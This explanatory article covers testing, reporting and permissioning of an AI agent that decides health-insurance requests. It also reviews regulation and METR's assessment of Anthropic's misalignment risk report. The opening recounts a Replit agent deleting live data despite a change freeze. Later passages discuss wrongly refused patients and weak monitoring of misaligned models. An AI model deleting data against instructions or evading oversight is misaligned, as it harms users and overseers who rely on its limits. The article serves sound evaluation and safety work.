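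Neither man's public account describes how Replit had tested the agent. The agent may have passed a test of this kind many times, or Replit may never have run one, so the case is not evidence that good test results failed to predict behaviour. A safer inference is that the agent, as deployed, had the power to delete live data and that an instruction was not enough to stop it.

The insurer should test whether its agent respects a freeze on changes, but it should also remove the agent's permission to delete records.

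### Ways to close the gap

Tabassi and colleagues recommend pilots, monitored trials with real users and continued monitoring, because contained benchmarks can't fully describe how an agent behaves. Each stage reveals different problems:

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying real cases without acting | Wrong decisions on current cases | People's reactions, effects on live systems, very rare failures |
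| Pilot with human approval | Faults in live connections and the workflow | Mistakes that the approver overlooks |
| Gradual release | Effects on real outcomes, including some adaptation | Rare failures, effects that appear only at full scale |
| Monitoring | Changes over time and unexpected failures | Errors that leave no visible sign |

The insurer can give the agent a copy of each new request and record its decision without acting on it, while a nurse handles the real case. Engineers call this shadow running. When the agent and the nurse disagree, a clinician decides who was right. The clinician should also review some cases where they agree, because both may be wrong. The insurer can also safely shadow-run agents that scored too poorly to be released, to find out whether test scores predict results on real requests.

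The replay becomes less realistic once the agent does something the nurse didn't. If the agent asks a clinic for a missing page, nobody will send it. Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to a coding agent. They had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original trace, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell the real runs from the imitations picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without the extra information, it was wrong only 11.6% of the time. This shows that a replay can be realistic, but not that it correctly forecasts how a new agent will behave.

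Replay is also a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The insurer still needs to test for those with dangerous requests it writes itself.

In a pilot with human approval, the agent works with the live systems and real clinics, but a nurse approves each decision before it takes effect. This can reveal an expired password, a confusing screen or a clinic that never answers the agent's questions. The insurer should save the agent's proposal before the nurse changes it. Otherwise, the insurer will measure only how well the agent and nurse do together. People overlook many mistakes, so the share of proposals that nurses reject is not the agent's error rate. Clinicians should therefore decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the agent's proposals.

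A successful pilot supports continuing with the nurse's approval step in place. If the insurer then removes that step to save time, it will be using a configuration that nobody has tried.

**Gradual release.** Suppose the insurer lets the agent act alone on a random 5% of its 10,000 monthly requests. About 25 of those 500 will be urgent, and at Agent B's success rate the agent would fail on about four. Even if it handled all 25 correctly, its true failure rate on urgent requests could still be as high as 11%. The insurer would do better to start with routine requests and leave urgent ones to nurses until it has stronger evidence.

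How the insurer chooses the 5% also matters. If it assigns individual requests at random, most doctors will deal with both the agent and the nurses, and may not change their habits. Assigning whole clinics shows more clearly how doctors adapt, but the insurer would need more requests for the same precision, because requests from one clinic tend to be alike. Neither method shows what will happen to the nurses' queue when the agent handles every request.

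Huo and colleagues advise organisations to decide, before releasing an agent, which of its actions need approval beforehand, which need review afterwards, and how to reverse a bad release.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks in tests and in live use, so that a difference between the results can warn of a regression. Huo and colleagues also recommend alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and linking each user's complaint to the trace of the run it concerns. The insurer could also track its mix of requests, its escalation rate and the share of refusals that doctors overturn on appeal.

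Clinicians also have to review a random sample of closed cases to find wrong refusals that nobody appeals. Before each release, the insurer should write down the error rate it expects in each stratum, then later compare it with what the clinicians find. A few releases won't prove that the test suite predicts well, but they can show whether the insurer's forecasts are regularly too optimistic.

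## How should results be reported and read before an operational decision?

The manager who decides whether to deploy an agent has seldom run the tests, so the decision depends heavily on how they are reported. Published reports are usually poor. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher had left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

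### What the report should contain

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST announced a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on testing language models and agent systems. The last part of the draft covers analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers how to quantify uncertainty, suggests giving results for individual tasks as well as totals, and says testers should qualify their claims.

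The Princeton researchers would also report the worst outcomes, the severity of failures and the variation between runs. They want every claim to specify whether the agent will work with a person or alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough when it works with a person but far too low when it works alone.

A report must also state which tasks its success rate covers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a second publication called AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (success on the tasks in the test) from *generalized accuracy* (success on the wider population of similar tasks). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The insurer's manager needs generalized accuracy, but its interval is wider, so a supplier has some reason to report the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy without labeling it.

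Caban would require reports to state the agreement between graders, the coefficient used, the threshold and the reason for choosing that coefficient. When scores decide whether a system goes into use, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that also handles missing verdicts and graded scales. This minimum is not an established standard. If the graders fall short of it, Caban advises keeping the threshold and concluding that the criterion is too vague to measure. In one study Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated AI replies about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

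Caban also offers a single figure for the whole test:

$$V_{\text{total}}\le V_1\times V_2\times V_3$$

Here V₁ is the share of tasks that experts consider valid, V₂ is the agreement between results with simulated and real users, and V₃ is the reliability of the graders. If their product is 0.50 or less, Caban would not base a consequential deployment decision on the scores without independent validation. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and it is rough. A test that just met Caban's minimums of 0.70 for simulated users and 0.80 for graders would need more than 89% of its tasks to be valid to exceed 0.50. An agreement coefficient also isn't the proportion of results that are correct, so it is hard to say what the product measures. The insurer would do better to report the three figures separately.

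NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) has templates for datasets and models but none for a deployed configuration. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems to future work because they judge practice there to be less mature. They define a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the model template excludes even a filter on the model's output. NAAIMES (2026), an international evaluation network, leaves out of its best-practice document the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents. The insurer therefore has to create its own form.

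### A short report on the insurer's agent

Suppose the insurer wants Agent B to decide routine requests alone and nurses to decide everything else. Its clinicians define a *harmful error* as a wrong refusal or the sending of a patient's file to a stranger. A filled-in report, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Agent B, release 14, with version numbers for the model, instructions, tools, permissions, sorting program and checks |
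| Proposed use | Deciding routine requests without a nurse |
| Limits fixed before the test | Routine requests: harmful errors 1%, wrong approvals 4%. Prohibited actions: none |
| Source of cases | 600 different requests, drawn at random within strata from the January to June log, one run each |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18, and 21 requests on which clinicians could not settle the right decision |
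| Graders | A program compared decisions with the clinicians' answers. Two clinicians separately judged all 150 refusals and disagreed on 3 (kappa 0.87) |
| Wrong approvals | 8 in 400 routine requests (upper limit 3.6%) |
| Prohibited actions | None seen in 600 runs |
| Regressions | 1 of 80 tasks newly fails, and reruns confirm it: a needless escalation |
| Governance overhead | Nurses receive 9% of routine requests, at 6 minutes each: 72 hours a month |
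| Present process | Nurses made 5 harmful errors on the same 400 routine requests and spend 800 hours a month on such work |
| Void if | Any part of the configuration changes, the coverage criteria change, the mix of requests leaves its stated range, or six months pass |

The results by stratum follow, with two-sided 95% intervals for success and one-sided 95% upper limits for harmful errors:

| Stratum | Share of requests | Runs | Success | Harmful errors | Upper limit |
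|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 400 | 94% (91% to 96%) | 2 | 1.6% |
| Incomplete | 15% | 100 | 92% (85% to 96%) | 3 | 7.6% |
| Urgent | 5% | 100 | 85% (77% to 91%) | 6 | 11.5% |

The report then describes each harmful error separately. These are the two on routine requests:

- The agent refused a covered knee scan because it took the end date of the patient's previous plan for that of the current one.
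- The agent refused a covered sleep study because it applied a list of exclusions from the patient's previous plan.

An annex would describe the other nine in the same way. A rate of 0.5% alone would not have shown that both routine errors involve patients who had changed plans. If the agent consistently confuses old plans with new ones, its errors may cluster each January, when many people change plans.

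### How to read it

The manager should check the proposed use and the exclusions before looking at any score. This test included no children, so even good results don't support letting the agent decide children's requests.

Kappa is an unstable measure of grader agreement when errors are rare. The two clinicians disagreed on 3 of 150 refusals, which gave a kappa of 0.87. Three more disagreements could have lowered it to 0.76, below Caban's proposed minimum, although the clinicians would still have agreed on 96% of the refusals. The report should therefore give the number of disagreements as well as kappa, and the manager should ask what the disagreements were about.

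A report should state which conditions would void its result, because they matter as much as the result. NIST's playbook for its AI risk framework advises organisations to assess how far measurements taken in one context carry over to others, and to review them when the setting, data or model changes. Zhou points out that in regulated software, a large enough shift in behaviour may even oblige a company to notify its regulator. The manager who signs the report should know which events would cancel the approval and who is watching for them.

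Before the test, the insurer has to write down the highest error rates it will tolerate. If managers saw an estimate of 0.5% first, they would probably choose a limit the agent had already met. It also helps to express each limit as a number of patients. With 8,000 routine requests a month, a 1% limit means accepting up to 80 wrongly refused patients a month.

For severe harm, the manager should compare the limit with the unfavourable end of the interval. The central estimate is a reasonable guide for something like nurses' hours, where the insurer can easily correct a wrong forecast the next month, but the insurer can't correct a wrong refusal that way.

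Expected harm is useful for comparing agents that have already passed every absolute limit, such as a ban on sending a patient's file to the wrong clinic. If the agent had done this in one of the 600 runs, its success rate would still be about 93%, and a weighted sum of harms would allow several hundred quick approvals to offset the leak. The insurer should not accept that trade, and should delay the release until it has removed the agent's ability to send files to unverified addresses and tested the block. This report records no prohibited actions in the 600 runs, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

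The upper limit on the agent's rate of harmful errors means little without a comparison to the present process. On the same 400 requests, the nurses made five harmful errors, or 1.25%, and the agent made two. They never both made a harmful error on the same request, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.45, which doesn't show that the agent is better than the nurses. But the nurses' upper limit is 2.6%, which weakens the case for treating them as the safe choice.

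Someone at the insurer will then suggest replacing the 1% limit with "no worse than the nurses". That may well be a better standard, and the insurer could have chosen it if it had measured the nurses first. But adopting it after the agent has missed the original limit would be changing the standard to fit the result. The agent's errors also differ in kind from the nurses' errors. Different nurses make different mistakes, which a colleague may notice, while every copy of the agent misreads a changed plan in the same way.

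### Two harmful errors in 400 runs

The central decision is whether the agent may refuse routine requests on its own. It made 2 harmful errors in 400 independent runs, an estimated rate of 0.5%, which is half the 1% limit. But the upper end of the interval is about 1.6%, so the test has not shown that the agent meets the limit.

The test also hasn't shown that the agent breaks the limit. Someone who started with no opinion about the error rate would now think there is about a 76% chance that it is below 1%. Many business decisions are made on worse odds, but the insurer decided in advance that it wanted 95% confidence, and if the error rate is actually above 1%, the agent would wrongly refuse more than 80 patients a month.

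The test was too small. With 400 runs, the agent could meet the limit only by making no harmful errors, because even one gives an upper limit of 1.2%. An agent with a true harmful-error rate of 0.5% had only a 13% chance of making none. The insurer could have calculated this before paying for any runs.

More testing is the obvious response, but it is expensive. A new test of 1,000 requests could allow four harmful errors, and an agent with a true harmful-error rate of 0.5% would pass it only 44% of the time. A test of 3,000 requests could allow 20, and the same agent would pass about 92% of the time. If each request costs $100 to write and $5 to run, the larger test would cost $315,000.

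Adding 230 requests to the original 400 would give the insurer a second look at the results, which it would have had to plan for beforehand with stricter limits. If it saw no more harmful errors, the upper limit would fall to about 1.0%, but that calculation ignores the second look.

**A narrower scope** might exclude patients who have changed plans in the past year. Suppose they account for 60 of the 400 requests, including both harmful errors. The other 340 would have no harmful errors and an upper limit of 0.9%. However, almost any set of failures has something in common, and drawing a boundary around them afterwards will always remove them from the results. Here a change of plan is a plausible cause, so the narrower scope is worth testing on new requests. The sorting program would also have to recognise a change of plan reliably.

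If **human approval** means that a nurse confirms or rejects each proposed refusal, the result depends on how many wrong refusals the nurse catches. The volunteers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped about 76% of unsafe actions. At that rate, the upper limit on wrong refusals would fall from 1.6% to about 0.4%. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would lower the limit only to 1.4%. Neither group was doing a nurse's job, so the insurer would have to measure how many wrong refusals its own nurses catch.

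It would be safer not to let the agent refuse requests. It would either approve a request or pass it to a nurse, who would decide without seeing what the agent would have done. A patient would then be wrongly refused only if the agent failed to approve the request and the nurse also got it wrong. The insurer can use its existing results to estimate how often this would happen. Suppose the agent approved all five requests that the nurses wrongly refused, and the nurses approved both requests that the agent wrongly refused. The combined process would then have made no harmful errors on the 400 requests, which gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the rate of such errors.

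Some of the savings would remain. If the agent would have refused 90 of the 400 routine requests, nurses would receive about 1,800 more requests a month, which would take 180 hours. Including the existing escalations, they would spend 252 hours a month on routine requests instead of 800.

**Keeping the agent out of use** would be right if it had taken a prohibited action that the insurer couldn't block, or if reviewing its work took as long as doing the work. But patients would still face the nurses' errors and the queue, as they do now.

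Based on these figures, the insurer should let the agent approve routine requests and leave every refusal to a nurse. The insurer chose this arrangement after seeing the results, so it has to confirm the choice in a pilot on new requests. It should monitor wrong approvals especially closely during the pilot, because an agent that can no longer refuse may start approving requests it would have refused before.

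### Matching permissions to evidence

This decision grants some permissions and withholds others, which is usually more sensible than a single verdict on the agent:

| Permission | What the test shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approve routine requests | Wrong approvals at most 3.6%, limit 4% | Grant, starting with a pilot |
| Refuse routine requests | Harmful errors at most 1.6%, limit 1% | Withhold |
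| Decide incomplete requests | Harmful errors could be as high as 7.6% | Withhold |
| Decide urgent requests | Harmful errors could be as high as 11.5% | Withhold |

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests four questions for rules about individual actions. Can a check detect the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply? Can the check intervene early enough without defeating the task? If it can't prevent a violation, will the records later show what happened?

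A program can enforce the rule that a letter must carry the right patient's number before the letter goes out. An auditor can check whether similar patients get similar decisions, but only later and across thousands of records, because nobody can judge this from one request. Deciding whether a doctor's notes show a medical need often takes judgement, so a clinician should make that decision.

Koch and Wellbrock drew their questions from 24 earlier sources and illustrated them with a purchasing agent, but ran no experiment. The questions can still help people avoid the common habit of responding to every worry about an agent with another automatic check. A program that tries to enforce a vague rule will block good work without making the agent much safer.

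### What official rules require

NIST's documents are voluntary, but some laws and regulators go further.

Article 9 of **the EU AI Act** requires the provider of a system the Act classes as high-risk to test it before it goes on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An organisation that uses the system must follow those instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. An insurer that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and user.

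The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential services such as health care. A private insurer's decision about one treatment does not clearly fall under either. The duties on listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so an insurer needs to check the current text before relying on either date.

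**US medical-device guidance** is most helpful on handling changes to an AI system. In December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, the maker of an AI device describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The agency reviews the plan in advance, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. In a January 2025 draft, the agency also asks for results by patient subgroup as well as overall. The insurer's agent is probably not a medical device, since US law excludes much administrative software, including software that determines eligibility for benefits. The insurer could still borrow the idea by agreeing with its managers in advance which changes need only the regression set and which need the full suite.

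Bank guidance has the longest history. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers, to keep monitoring the models in use, and to compare their forecasts with what happened. That guidance long predates AI agents, and regulators have since revisited it, so a bank has to check which text applies and whether it covers generative AI.

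A narrower California law may matter more to an American health insurer than any of these. Since January 2025, it has barred health plans from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. A California plan therefore can't let the agent make such refusals alone, however well it performs in tests.

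### Accepting a conclusion without accepting the evidence

A reviewer can think a report's conclusion is probably right and still find its evidence inadequate. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It divided its argument into eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, so a reader could accept some and dispute others.

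That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

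How long a conclusion holds depends partly on the reason for it. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, a more capable model could overturn the conclusion even if every safeguard stayed the same. Similarly, the insurer's agent might make few wrong refusals because it escalates most hard cases. If an engineer then reduced escalations to save nurses' time, the agent might make more wrong refusals.

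Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They said that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The insurer's manager should likewise ask outside reviewers which traces they read, who chose them, and whether the supplier could have stopped an unfavourable review.

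METR had much better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low. If the insurer set such a threshold at three overturned refusals in a month, a fourth should start an investigation even if the agent's overall error rate were still within its limit.
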